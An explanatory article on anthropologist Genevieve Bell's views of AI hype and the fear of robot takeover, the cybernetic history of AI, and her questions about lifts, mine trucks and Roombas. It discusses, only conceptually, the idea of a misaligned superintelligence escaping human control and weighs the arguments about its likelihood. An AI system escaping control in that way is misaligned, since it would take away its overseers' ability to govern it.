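# Genevieve Bell on AI hype, robot takeover and the AI already in use

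## Who is Genevieve Bell, and why does she study AI as a system?

Genevieve Bell (born 1967) is an Australian anthropologist who joined the American chipmaker Intel in 1998 and later founded the School of Cybernetics at the Australian National University (ANU). In talks and interviews since 2016, she has argued that the fear of a robot takeover, in which machines escape human control and rule or kill people, comes more from old stories such as *Frankenstein* than from forecasts. She would rather people ask who builds, runs and is responsible for the automated systems already around them. Bell treats AI as a system of machines, people and their surroundings, and she thinks the founders of the field stopped considering most of that system in 1955.

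A few terms recur in the debate she has joined. A *sociotechnical* approach considers a technology together with the people, institutions and habits that shape it and are shaped by it. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Many people who put existential risk first fear a misaligned superintelligence.

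Bell studies AI that falls short of superintelligence. In *Why we need a cybernetic future*, a 2020 essay for engineers, she wrote, "I am not talking generalised intelligence and singularity" (the singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence runs away from human control). She was describing an earlier time, when AI is good enough for companies to put it into a great many machines, and those machines make imperfect decisions that affect people's lives.

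### From field sites to Intel and back

Bell's mother, Diane Bell, is also an anthropologist, and Bell spent part of her childhood at her mother's field sites in Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory. She told Alice Gibb, in an interview for the advisory firm Brunswick, that her mother had taught her she had a moral duty to make the world better for everyone. To Bell, this usually meant making it better for people who were not in the room when others made decisions for them. When she studies the history of AI, she also asks who was in the room.

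Bell earned a doctorate in anthropology at Stanford in 1998, with a thesis on the Carlisle Indian Industrial School, a boarding school for Native American children. Intel hired her the same year. By her account, her path to Intel started when an engineer in a Palo Alto bar asked what she did and, on hearing that she studied people, asked why. At Intel she studied how people in different cultures used technology, and in 2005 she started the company's first user-experience group.

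Bell returned to Australia in 2017 and set up the 3A Institute at ANU that September, in partnership with the data-science arm of the national science agency. The three As stand for autonomy, agency and assurance, and she later used them to form a set of questions to ask about any automated system. Assurance is how people establish that a system is safe and does what it should. ANU described the institute's aim as a new applied science for a data-driven economy. In *After the Pandemic*, a lecture to public servants, Bell (2021) spoke of a new branch of engineering that would take AI "safely, sustainably, and responsibly to scale". She uses the railway as a precedent. When steam engines spread two centuries ago, engineers had to learn how to run them in large numbers without endangering people.

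The institute's work led to the School of Cybernetics, which opened in January 2021 with Bell as its first director. She was vice-chancellor (chief executive) of ANU from January 2024 to September 2025.

### Cybernetics and the helmsman

The school's name revives a word from the 1940s. Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, published *Cybernetics* in 1948 and defined his subject as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Bell tells the story at length in a podcast interview, Thriving on Overload's *Genevieve Bell on the history and relevance of Cybernetics* (2023). The first computers were huge, loud and smelly, and people didn't know what to call them. "Calculator" seemed too small, so many settled on "giant brain". Then Wiener's book, though dense and full of equations, became a bestseller. American Heritage's *1948 Fifty Years Ago* also describes its success.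 The book came out in the autumn and caught on slowly, but American intellectuals were avidly discussing it by the end of the year.

Wiener took the word "cybernetics" from the Greek *kybernetes*, a helmsman. Bell imagines he had a small boat in mind, in which the person steering can feel the water through the hull. The helmsman moves the rudder, the boat turns, the water pushes back, and the helmsman feels the push and corrects. This loop is feedback, which Bell defines as a system's output becoming its future input. Nobody could explain the boat's course from the rudder alone. The Greek word also carries a sense of governing, and Bell is sure Wiener was playing on that.

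Bell told Gibb that cybernetics is the theory and practice of building complex systems that hold "humans, technology and the ecology in a constant dynamic relationship". She gives the environment a larger role than Wiener, whose definition mentions only the animal and the machine, and she says she is reinterpreting him for another century.

Studying a driverless car as a system means studying its software and sensors along with roads, other drivers and traffic law. In 2020, Bell complained about engineering teams that were trying to put such vehicles on roads without understanding the social and political side of transport. Her school, the ANU School of Cybernetics, often avoids the term "AI". Its paper *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* uses "cyber-physical systems" instead, meaning systems that sense their surroundings, infer something from the data and act on the physical world.

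Wiener was one of many people discussing cybernetics. Between 1946 and 1953 the Macy Foundation, an American philanthropy, sponsored ten conferences on the subject. The anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson helped organise them, and mathematicians, physicists, psychologists and philosophers attended. Bell's 2021 essay *Touching the future* lists some of the topics: memory, the consciousness of octopuses, how children learn, and abstract linguistics. The atomic bomb was a recent memory, and by her account the participants wanted a less destructive future for technology and worried about how to fit people, culture and the environment into their theories. She quotes Mead's later remark that "nobody knew how to manage this thing yet". Bell has taken the conferences' mix of disciplines and their arguing as a model for her own school.

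The historian Thomas Haigh emphasizes a different aspect of the meetings in *Conjoined Twins* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). He writes that a central topic was how brains relate to computers and whether machines can learn from their environments. So the wish to model the mind predates AI. Bell concedes this in *Touching the future*, where she traces the beginnings of the AI agenda to the Macy conversations.

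### The 1955 proposal

The term "artificial intelligence" first appeared in August 1955, in a funding proposal. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for support for ten men to work at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire for two months the next summer. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence, including learning, could in theory be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They hoped to get machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

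Bell often returns to this conjecture. "AI was never a technology; it was always a research agenda", she said on Thriving on Overload. She reads the conjecture as the industrial idea that if thinking is broken into small pieces, as a factory breaks up a job, a machine can do each piece. She also notes that Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM wrote it with two young academics, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. In Seriously Social's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 podcast interview, she concludes that AI combined commercial, military and academic interests from the start. In *Touching the future*, she says the plan left out people, culture and a sense of the wider world.

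The proposal supports Bell's point about the research agenda. It contains a conjecture and seven topics for study, but no machine. Haigh goes further and calls early AI a brand that helped researchers at a few elite institutions attract money and status.

The production line, though, is Bell's addition. The four men asked for precise description and did not mention small pieces. One of their seven topics was "neuron nets", networks of simulated nerve cells that might form concepts, which Haigh traces to cybernetics. Almost everything that people now call AI is a neural network trained on large amounts of data, without anyone first writing down how each skill works. Haigh regards this as a profound break with earlier approaches. Bell told Seriously Social that "Nothing, in some ways, has changed" since 1956. She was right about the goals, but her claim is less convincing when it includes the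 method of breaking intelligence into pieces.

She also softens one of the goals, speaking of a machine that learns for itself instead of the four men's machines that improve themselves. Their proposal has a separate entry on self-improvement, which they thought a truly intelligent machine would probably do. Much of the later worry about superintelligence starts from that idea.

Several details in her accounts are slips:

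- **Funding.** She told Seriously Social that IBM, Bell Telephones and RAND, a research body that worked for the US Air Force, had co-funded the conference with some academics. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for it. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled asking for $15,000 and getting $7,500. Judith Hertog, in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, writes that the foundation did not think much of the proposal.
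- **Posts.** Shannon was a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, not its chief technology officer. McCarthy was an assistant professor and Minsky a junior fellow at Harvard, and both had already finished their doctorates.
- **Dates.** On Thriving on Overload she placed the Macy conferences between about 1943 and 1950. Her essays have the correct years.
- **ENIAC.** She credits this early electronic computer to the mathematician John von Neumann. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly designed it, for the US Army.

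The mistake about funding matters most, because it concerns whose interests AI served. Two of the four proposers did work for large companies, but McCarthy recalled that IBM tolerated AI without being interested in it, and stopped tolerating it in 1959. The military also supported early AI work. In a second column, *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM, Haigh notes that RAND employed Allen Newell and Herbert Simon when they began their famous theorem-proving program, and that the Air Force and the Navy supported Minsky's early work at MIT. He adds that AI was not unusual in this, since military agencies supplied about 80% of all federal research and development money in the 1950s.

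Scholars disagree about whose aims the funding served. Haigh cites Yarden Katz, who sees AI as having consistently served militarism and capitalism. Haigh is inclined to see the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War spending to their own obsessions. Bell's claim that all three interests were present holds up, provided it isn't taken to mean that companies or generals set the agenda in 1955.

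### What AI left behind

Bell told Gibb she felt that "something got lost" in the move from cybernetics to AI. Researchers set out to make a machine simulate the brain, and she thinks the habit of working on pieces made people careless about how the pieces fit back together. She compared it to talking about food by listing ingredients without ever mentioning the dish. In her 2020 essay, she names three ideas that were lost: dynamic systems that include technology, people and ecology; feedback; and the need for people to inquire critically into the world they are making.

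McCarthy confirmed in his *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield* (1989) that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to get away from cybernetics. SysCoI's *John McCarthy and the ‘AI’ schism from ‘cybernetics’* (2024) reproduces the passage. He thought the concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid either accepting Wiener as a guru or arguing with him. Haigh adds that during the 1960s AI's leaders drew firm boundaries to exclude some of what they had inherited from cybernetics.

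So Bell has good grounds for saying that AI came out of cybernetics "even as it seeks to erase it". Her account of what the founders rejected is less well supported. McCarthy objected to a technical method and to a man he preferred to avoid. He did not object to anthropology or ecology in that passage. The proposal, which planned one summer's work for ten men, left out the study of society but did not argue against it. Her criticism probably applies less to the four men who wrote the proposal than to the people who later put AI into cars and power grids without adding what had been left out.

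Bell calls this way of revisiting the history "decolonising AI". She used the phrase for a lecture in Sydney on 12 September 2018, announced in the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia's *2018 Fay Gale Lecture #1* (2018). The abstract in *Fay Gale Memorial Lecture* (Bell, 2018) presents decolonisation as a tool for disrupting the research agenda of 1956 and finding other lines of descent. On Thriving on Overload, she explained more fully that she uses "colonise" to mean taking over with some violence, erasing what was there and imposing one kind of order. Decolonising AI means asking whose interests its first ideas served and what they displaced.

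Her examples of what they pushed aside include the automata built by the Banu Musa brothers and al-Jazari, engineers of the medieval Islamic world, and Japan's *karakuri* tradition of mechanical figures. These makers, she says, cared about beauty, grace, ritual or pleasure, and were not trying to describe thought so that a machine could copy it. She also points to Angie Abdilla and Tyson Yunkaporta, who are asking in Australia what AI would look like if its builders began from kinship and responsibility. The historian Jonnie Penn explores a related idea in *Animo nullius*, which compares the early language of machine intelligence with *terra nullius*, the doctrine under which colonisers treated inhabited land as belonging to no one. Bell's examples show that people have wanted things other than efficiency from automation, but they give much less guidance on how to build or govern a system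 today.

### Her main talks, interviews and essays on AI

Most of what Bell has said about AI and the fear of it is spoken and brief. The main occasions are:

- November 2016: interview with the *Observer*, a British newspaper
- 26 October 2017: Boyer Lecture for the Australian Broadcasting Corporation
- 20 March 2018: Bell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Public Sector*, a talk to public servants in Canberra
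- 12 September 2018: Fay Gale Lecture, "Decolonising Artificial Intelligence?"
- 2020: interview with Ginger Gorman for Seriously Social
- October 2020: TED talk, Bell's *6 big ethical questions about the future of AI*
- November 2020: essay, *Why we need a cybernetic future*
- 2021: essay, *Touching the future*, in the *Griffith Review*
- 29 November 2021: Garran Oration, *After the Pandemic*
- About 2023: interview with Alice Gibb for Brunswick
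- 13 September 2023: interview with Ross Dawson for Thriving on Overload

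## Why does Bell distrust both the fear of robot takeover and the hype?

Bell thinks the fear of robot takeover and the hype about AI do similar damage. In both cases people believe they already know what AI will lead to, so they stop asking who is building a machine and who will gain from it. She made this argument in parts over about ten years, and she took the fear more seriously at some times than at others.

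### Her statements from 2013 to 2023

Bell was making this argument before her 2016 interviews, in a keynote to ethnographers who work in industry, transcribed in EPIC's *Magic Thinking* (2013). She had been showing her Intel colleagues a 47-second video in which a Furby, a toy that babbles, talks to Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Bell thought people might come to have relationships of care and trust with machines that, like Siri, could listen as well as talk. The engineers told her that if a machine could have a relationship with us, it would kill us next. She wanted to know how "seemingly rational engineers" had reached that conclusion so quickly.

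Bell explains the fear of robots through a history of European thought. Clocks, telescopes and microscopes made the world measurable, and people stopped believing in magic. Then Descartes declared "I think, therefore I am", which made thinking what sets people apart. From then on, she argues, anything else that could think looked like a threat. Craftsmen built lifelike machines, such as Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical duck, which waddled, ate and seemed to digest. In the 1810s the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed the machines that threatened their livelihoods. Mary Shelley heard about those disputes as a girl and later wrote *Frankenstein*. Bell traces to that novel the idea that a creation will try to kill us once it is intelligent enough.

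Her plot summary is more interesting than the moral she draws from it. In the EPIC keynote, she says the creature studies people and tries to become human, and turns on them only after they reject it. In her version, the violence follows from how people treated the creature, and intelligence alone doesn't explain it.

Bell continued the theme in a September 2014 lecture, later published as an article, which gave a short history of robots and of how people imagine technology as alive. She stated the theory most briefly in an interview, Splinter's *Why we fear technology*, where she said that when magic goes away, "the fear attaches itself to the technology". She said trains, electricity, radio and television had all set off the same moral panic, and that people had once seen cars as "rapacious monsters designed to kill children".

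Bell's best-known statement, "Humanity's greatest fear is about being irrelevant", provided the headline for *Genevieve Bell* (Tucker, 2016), a November 2016 interview for the *Observer*. In it, she traced the anxiety about AI to *Frankenstein* and to the golem, a clay figure that comes to life in Jewish legend. She also cited the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, and asked whether we will give AI the tools to kill us. By putting the question this way, she makes people responsible for the outcome but also concedes that a machine might use the tools.

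A month later, Bell turned to the hype. In *Genevieve Bell on bringing more people into the AI conversation*, Webb (2016) reported Bell's complaint that discussion of AI lacked history and needed more philosophers, poets and social scientists. In the same conversation with O'Reilly, a technology publisher, Bell described a "wow-ahh-hmm curve". People first find a new technology amazing, then wonder if it is going to kill them, and finally ask whether that is all it does. She put AI in the middle of the curve. The press was presenting it as both the answer to everything and a deadly threat, while a few critics had started to question the decisions behind it. The curve describes a common sequence of moods, but it doesn't show which mood suits a particular technology, and a machine could be amazing and dangerous at once.

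In 2017 Bell warned against both the fear and the hype. At Web Directions, an Australian technology conference, she criticised a World Economic Forum chart that divides the last 250 years into four industrial revolutions, because there was "not a human in sight". She also thought it was too comforting, because it implied that societies would come through this upheaval as they had the previous three. In the same talk she observed that stories about things coming to life nearly always end badly. The exception she named was Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, fictional rules that stop robots from harming people, but she didn't find them reassuring because they were "science fiction, not science fact".

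In her *Guardian* article that October, *In our focus on the digital, have we lost our sense*, Bell (2017) asked readers to get past "the easy seduction of killer robots". She wanted them to respond to the next such story by asking about the technology's history, vested interests, beneficiaries and wider context. In the full article, which Rise Up Times reprinted, she also complained of "a lot of hype and not so much measured discussion".

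Bell gave her most flippant answer in a March 2018 talk to public servants in Canberra. She said that people constantly ask futurists when the robots will kill us, and that she could report it was "not this week" and possibly not before their taxes were due. She then moved on to robotic vacuum cleaners without giving any reason to think the danger was distant or unreal.

Two years later she was much more careful. When Ginger Gorman, the host of Seriously Social, asked her why it was unhelpful to see AI as either a menace or a saviour, Bell called such narratives "incredibly reductive". She said that talk of a menace makes it easy to dismiss people's fears as something Hollywood put there, when there are good reasons to be cautious about powerful new systems that can spread very quickly. She also said that whenever people had been too optimistic about a technical system, they hadn't thought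 about it properly.

She also told Gorman that the fears "are not irrational", and gave the history of the twentieth century as a reason. Mori is known for the "uncanny valley", an idea he outlined in 1970 to explain why machines that look nearly human so often repulse people (Nextgov, *What Exactly is a Robot?*, 2016). Bell reports a different argument of his, that people who fear robots are projecting their fear of what human beings do to each other, such as bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

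Mori's point is a good one about responsibility, but it does less to settle what machines might do. No machine in 1945 could have chosen to drop a bomb, so we can infer little about a machine that makes its own plans from the fact that people chose to. Bell's "not irrational" also covers less than it may seem to. She was endorsing the fear of what people do with powerful technology, and the worry that dense computer systems are hard to see into and explain. She didn't say it was reasonable to expect machines to escape human control.

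Gibb (2023) asked Bell whether AI tools such as ChatGPT worried her. Bell said she had recently been in a room of "very smart people" who were trying to explain that robots would inevitably kill us all. She replied that everyone had grown up with science fiction in which the computer understands us and then kills us, and that the new technology felt "uncanny and familiar" because of those stories. She told Gibb that the stories were about "what might happen, not what was going to happen". Asked if she was an optimist or a pessimist, she said she was neither and was committed to building a future she wanted to live in.

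### The argument, step by step

Bell never set these thoughts out in order. Put together, they make roughly this argument:

1. For centuries people, mostly in the West, have told stories in which a creation comes to life and turns on its makers.
2. People who grew up with those stories meet a machine that talks or seems to think, find it familiar, and expect the ending they know.
3. While they watch the machine, they pay less attention to the people who build it, fund it and profit from it.
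4. Stories in which technology saves everyone also stop people asking questions, because a machine that is going to fix everything doesn't seem to need any.
5. People should therefore question both kinds of story, and ask who made a system, in whose interests, and what world it is helping to create.

The first step is solid for Europe and America. Her evidence that the fear is Western is thinner. Besides the Islamic and Japanese automata, it consists of a conversation near Tokyo that she recounted in 2013. She had seen a road sign marking a zone for autonomous robots, and asked her companions in the car if it worried them. They said that Americans thought technology would kill them, but that this was just science fiction, and that in Japan robots were friends. The anecdote shows that the fear isn't universal, but the views of a few people are weak evidence about Japan as a whole.

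Those companions' ease also raises a difficulty for her, because they attributed it partly to the friendly robots in the comic books they grew up with. If growing up with *Terminator* films is a reason to discount someone's fear, the companions' calm is open to the same objection, since neither group learned anything about a particular machine from its films or comics.

The engineers are her best evidence for the second step, since by her account they went straight from conversation to death. The third step matters most for her politics and has the least support. She says what people ought to be asking, but she offers no evidence that those who worry about killer robots ask it less often than others do. A frightening story may make people more curious about who is in charge.

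The abstract in *Talking to Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2017) advertised a talk with the line "the AI of our imagination, is the AI we have built". In 2013 Bell had described technology and the way people talk about it as reinforcing each other. If engineers take their ideas from stories, those stories have some influence on the machines they build, and it is harder to treat the stories only as a way of playing out old anxieties.

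### Does it matter where a fear comes from?

The obvious objection is that a belief can have a poor origin and still be true. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Bell could be entirely right about *Frankenstein* and the golem, and a takeover could still happen.

Her own examples strengthen the objection. She includes the Luddites in her history of the fear, and they were right that the machines threatened their livelihoods. Early critics of the car exaggerated its makers' intentions, but road crashes now kill more than a million people a year. Other fears were groundless, such as the physicians' warning that the human body could not travel faster than 60 miles an hour. Splinter's interviewer concluded that most of the specific fears had been misplaced but the general ones were correct, since steam engines did pollute and radio did carry propaganda.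 Because the record is so mixed, we can't tell from past panics whether people are wrong this time.

The origin of a belief matters when the person has no other reason for holding it. If the Intel engineers expected death only because they had seen it in films, Bell removed their one reason, and they should have become less confident. The people in the 2023 room are harder to judge because Bell says they were trying to explain their view to her but doesn't report the explanation. They may have been repeating science fiction, or they may have had an argument about how AI systems acquire goals, which would have to be judged on its own merits. Many people who put existential risk first have arguments of that kind, and Bell's history of stories doesn't address them.

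The best defense of Bell is that she was explaining why takeover *feels* inevitable, not trying to prove it impossible. A person can reject the claim that takeover is inevitable and still think the risk is serious. On this reading, Bell and a worried AI researcher could agree that takeover is possible but preventable, and still disagree about how likely it is and what prevention requires.

Much of what she said fits this reading. In 2023 she objected to the word "inevitable", and her distinction between what might happen and what was going to happen leaves the possibility open. In 2020 she said there was always a reason to be cautious. Her 2016 question about giving AI the tools would make little sense if she thought no AI could ever use them.

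Other remarks by Bell fit the modest reading badly. In 2013 she called the leap from Furby to Siri to the Terminator a "cuckoo-bananas sequence". She told Gibb that growing up with a story doesn't make it true, which is correct, but added that we do ourselves no service by imagining that it is. That sounds more like advice to stop considering takeover than to estimate its chances. She gave no probability and didn't say what evidence would make her more worried. Overall, her words support the modest reading better than the dismissive one, but she seems to have moved between the two depending on the audience, and she probably never had to choose.

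### Did she call existential risk a distraction?

None of Bell's known statements on takeover calls existential risk a distraction from the harm AI does now, though readers often expect her to say this. The closest is her 2017 line about the "easy seduction of killer robots", since people seduced by one subject are presumably neglecting another. But she was writing about killer robots in popular stories, and she didn't accuse anyone of spreading the fear to hide something.

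Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender make the claim outright in their *Scientific American* article, *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in Noema, comes closer to Bell's version, arguing that a line of science fiction from Asimov to William Gibson now serves as a "quasi-political forecast". It also makes an accusation that Bell doesn't, that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it.

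In 2010 Bell and the computer scientist Paul Dourish published a book about "ubiquitous computing", the plan to put small computers into everyday surroundings. They criticised technologists for fixing on a "proximate future" that is always about to arrive. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, Burrell (2023) summarised their view that this focus distracts us from the present and excuses technologists from responsibility for it. Burrell then applied the idea to a 2023 statement in which AI executives and researchers said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

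Burrell's extension is reasonable, but Bell and Dourish were writing about a future of greater ease and efficiency that technologists promised, not one they feared. Technologists can excuse the faults of today's products with a promise that is always about to come true, but a warning of extinction may lead people to demand stricter control of the companies behind those products. Anyone who attributes the distraction claim to Bell is inferring it from what she chose to emphasise.

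She doesn't appear to have settled the matter since. In 2024 or 2025, while she was vice-chancellor of ANU, she discussed AI's past and future on *AI*, a podcast from the software company Atlassian. Atlassian's description mentions films and science fiction, so she was evidently still interested in the stories, but it includes no view of hers on takeover. Her last known statement on takeover is from 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release.

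## Which AI systems does Bell point to, and who should answer for them?

Bell's usual examples of AI are lifts, mine trucks and vacuum cleaners. She told Seriously Social that she started talking about lifts when she realised that science fiction, Douglas Adams aside, has almost no killer lifts. People can therefore think about a lift without already having an ending in mind. Each of these machines has a maker, an owner and people who have to live with it, so people can ask who should answer for it.

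### Lifts and mine trucks

She means the kind of lift found in newer office towers, where you press a button in the lobby and find none in the carriage. She says the system has tracked the building's traffic over time and learned that people tend to go out for coffee at 11:30, so a lift is waiting before anyone calls it. She describes this as "a lightweight AI system".

Bell conflates two lift features. The missing buttons are a sign of destination dispatch, in which passengers enter their floor in the lobby and a controller puts people going to nearby floors in the same carriage. Schindler, a Swiss lift maker, was selling such a system in the early 1990s, and it doesn't need to learn from data. The other feature is predicting the coffee rush. Some controllers use past traffic to decide where to park empty carriages, and they can do this in lifts that still have buttons. They forecast demand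 from the crowd, not from each passenger, so Bell's remark that the lift "knew you were going to press that button" is an exaggeration unless the lift also reads your access card.

The truck example comes from a dinner at a mine in the Pilbara, an iron-ore region of Western Australia, where someone asked Bell what AI was and she pointed to the site's autonomous dump trucks. Rio Tinto began testing driverless trucks in the region in 2008, so this is fairly old AI. Mines suit driverless trucks because the company controls the roads and who uses them.

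In her 2018 talk to public servants in Canberra, Bell said computers would do best in the short term at work that is "data rich, rule heavy, stationary, homogeneous". Her example was IBM's Watson in cancer care, a poor choice, since IBM sold off much of its Watson health business in 2022. Her rule is also out of date, because general-purpose models now write software and carry out long tasks that fit none of those four descriptions.

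### The Roomba and its maps

Bell told the same audience that the Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner made by the American company iRobot, was the most significant installation of robots on the planet, with about 10 million in homes. She said iRobot's chief executive had revealed the year before that Roombas collected data as well as dust. The company could map every home its robots had been in and tell from the dust who lived there, whether they had pets and how old the children were. She said he gave up selling the data to the highest bidder only after people objected.

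Much of this is wrong or overstated. The story came from a 2017 Reuters interview with iRobot's chief executive, Colin Angle. MIT Technology Review's *Your Roomba Is Also Gathering Data About the Layout of Your Home* quotes him describing the services a smart home could offer with a map "that the user has allowed to be shared". Reuters soon corrected its article, replacing "sell maps" with "share maps for free with customer consent", according to Gizmodo's *Roomba CEO Swears That He Will Never Sell Maps of Users*. The interviewer in IEEE Spectrum's *Interview iRobot CEO Colin Angle on Privacy and Robots in the Home* (2017) thought iRobot probably hadn't deserved the controversy. All of this happened months before Bell spoke.

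"Every home" is also too strong, because iRobot sold its first mapping Roomba in 2015 and Bell herself said that only about 30% had cameras. The claim about dust is the hardest to believe, because a Roomba can sense how much debris it picks up, but that amount doesn't reveal the children's ages.

Her underlying worry about who owns such data, where they are kept and how long they stay useful has held up better than her facts. Amazon agreed to buy iRobot in 2022, then dropped the deal in January 2024 because it saw no way to get approval from the European Union. Davis (2026), in *iRobot Debuts Five Self-Emptying Roombas, Most Under $1,000*, recounts that iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and announced a new owner. The buyer was Picea, the Chinese company that made its vacuum cleaners. In July 2026 iRobot launched five new models in the United States, the most expensive of which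 has laser mapping and cameras. Mangalam (2026), in *The US foreign-made robot crackdown is coming for future Roombas too*, reports that new US limits on foreign-made robots could keep later models off the market.

A family that agreed in 2017 to let iRobot keep a map of its home could not have known who would control the company eight years later. Angle may have been sincere when he promised never to sell the maps, but keeping that promise depended on who owned iRobot, and the company has since changed hands.

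### Pay data and the past

In Bell's hypothetical pay example, a government wants to close the gap between men's and women's pay, so it builds an AI tool to set salaries in place of biased managers. The tool learns from existing salaries, in which women earn about 70 to 80 cents for each dollar a man earns, so it keeps offering women less. Bell said that data are always about the past and always partial, because they include only what somebody collected.

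She is right about any tool that predicts what an employer would have paid. Deleting gender from the records doesn't solve the problem, because job titles, career breaks and part-time hours carry much of the same information. Amazon found this out when an experimental recruiting tool, trained on ten years of résumés mostly from men, learned to mark down résumés that mentioned women's clubs.

But an employer can use the same records to measure the pay gap, then instruct the tool to offer equal pay for equal work. Bell allowed for this, saying that anyone who reweights the data is arguing for a world that doesn't exist yet, which is different from ordinary evidence-based policy. Somebody has to choose the target, and the public can ask that person to defend it.

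Rules written by hand can also carry their author's assumptions. Bell described an American dating site whose founder was certain that men only liked women shorter than themselves. He built this belief into the matching rules, and by her account a customer who liked tall women sued.

### AI as a steam engine

Bell said in Canberra that "AI is no more and no less than the steam engine", and that people were failing to discuss the trains, boats and machinery it would power. Later in 2018 she told an army conference that AI was the engine "for a railway we haven't built yet" (Bell, *The Character of Future Indo-Pacific land forces*). CIO New Zealand's *The anthropologist asking critical questions around AI* reports her saying at a business-software event that year that steam had also changed how people thought about time, space and commerce.

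The comparison draws attention to how a technology is used. Once a steam engine is put in a locomotive, it needs track, signals, a timetable and rules about who pays after a crash. AI in a lift or a truck likewise involves passengers, inspectors and insurers.

The comparison with steam leaves out the danger of the engine itself. Boilers exploded and killed passengers, and the US Congress passed steamboat safety laws in 1838 and 1852 that covered the boilers as well as the boats. The comparison fits large language models even less well, because people use them directly through a chat window, and a single model can write code, give advice and operate other software. Someone who fears a takeover is worried about the AI itself, so talking about the systems built around it won't reassure them.

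### The 3A Institute's questions

Bell's institute at ANU started with three questions, named in its title. She had five by the time of the army speech, and in her October 2020 TED talk Bell presented six:

- Autonomy is how far a system runs without a person directing it. Bell compares the degrees of autonomy to children of different ages. A teenager may go out but has to check in and can't take the new car, while parents of a 20-year-old have other worries.
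- Agency is what a system may do, on whose behalf, and who can override it. Her example is the hook turn, a peculiar right turn that drivers make in central Melbourne. A driverless car has to make it there and must never try it in Sydney. Someone has to write and update those rules, and decide whether the emergency services can order every car off the road.
- Assurance covers more than safety. Bell also puts security, liability, privacy and the ability to explain a decision under this heading.
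- Indicators are the measures of success. She doubts that productivity and efficiency are enough.
- Interfaces are the ways people and a system deal with each other, including how people know what they are dealing with. She asks what the equivalent would be of the L plate on a learner driver's car.
- Intentionality is the purpose of a system, including who set it and whom it serves.

The last question, about intent, matters most to the institute. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *About 3A Institute* calls it "in some ways the first". Bell, Daniell and McLennan (2019) also called purpose the most important aspect of a system, and added a question about context, which asks where the system ends and its surroundings begin.

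The first two questions overlap. In the army speech, Bell defined agency as how much an object can do without referring to its rules or to a person, which is what most people mean by autonomy. In 2019 she and her colleagues asked whether a system would "act or exert power on behalf of others". The 2019 question is more useful because it includes the owner.

In discussing assurance, Bell mistakenly described deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, as another name for unsupervised learning, in which a machine looks for patterns in unlabelled data. Engineers train many deep networks on labelled examples. The mistake doesn't affect her practical point that if a system can't explain what it did, people may have to keep it out of fields where someone will later investigate the decision.

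### The questions applied to a lift

The following answers are illustrative and are not Bell's. They concern a hypothetical 30-storey office tower with six lifts, keypads in the lobby and a controller that learns from the building's traffic.

The lifts have a good deal of autonomy, since the controller assigns carriages to floors without an attendant. Their agency is narrow, because they can make you wait but can't skip a floor unless the landlord has set them to, and a fire alarm overrides everything. Assurance is strong for the brakes and doors, which inspectors already know how to test. It is weaker for the scheduling software, because a lift that always prioritises certain floors can still pass a safety inspection.

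The first problem is the choice of indicators. If the landlord asks for the shortest average wait, the controller may serve the busy floors well and leave a few people on a quiet floor waiting for minutes. Measuring the longest wait as well would expose this. The interface suits regular users, but a blind visitor needs a keypad that speaks, and anyone who changes their mind inside the lift has no button to press. Intentionality is also a problem, because the landlord may want to save electricity while the tenants want to get to work. If the lift reads access cards, an employer could also use it to record when staff arrive, which nobody would guess from looking at it.

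Questions about what the landlord is measuring, and why, are harder here than the question of autonomy, the subject of most robot stories.

### Who is responsible?

Bell doesn't name a single person or body to answer for an AI system. She told Seriously Social that driverless cars are "not absolved" from existing rules on car safety, so governments should start by checking which laws already apply. Other laws need to change. She said that ideas about privacy don't fit the way organisations now use data, and that a contact-tracing app can lead one person to violate another's privacy by accident. Regulators and policymakers also have to learn enough about the technology to oversee it.

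Bell argues that responsibility covers a system's whole life, from design through regulation to decommissioning, "because these things are not built forever". On that last stage, Shahzad (2026), in *What To Do With An Old Roomba Robot You No Longer Want*, warns owners to prepare a Roomba before handing it on, because it stores their home's layout and Wi-Fi details.

When responsibility is spread so widely, each party can blame another. Bell spoke in Canberra just after a self-driving Uber test car, with a safety driver at the wheel, killed a pedestrian in Arizona. She said little was known yet, and suggested that computers hand over control faster than people can react. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash, and that the driver had been looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber's safety practices. Prosecutors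 decided Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Bell's questions would have drawn attention to Uber's decisions, but they don't settle how to divide the blame.

### The Brewarrina fish traps and the cost of energy

Bell's model of a good technical system is a set of fish traps on the Barwon River at Brewarrina, in northern New South Wales, on Ngemba land. She visited them in December 2018. Low dry-stone walls form weirs and ponds across the river. The walls are built at different heights to suit different water levels, and they have gates that catch fish swimming upstream or down. Sea Gardens' *Baiame’s ngunnhu* gives their total length as 1.8 kilometres. The traps fed the several Aboriginal nations that met there.

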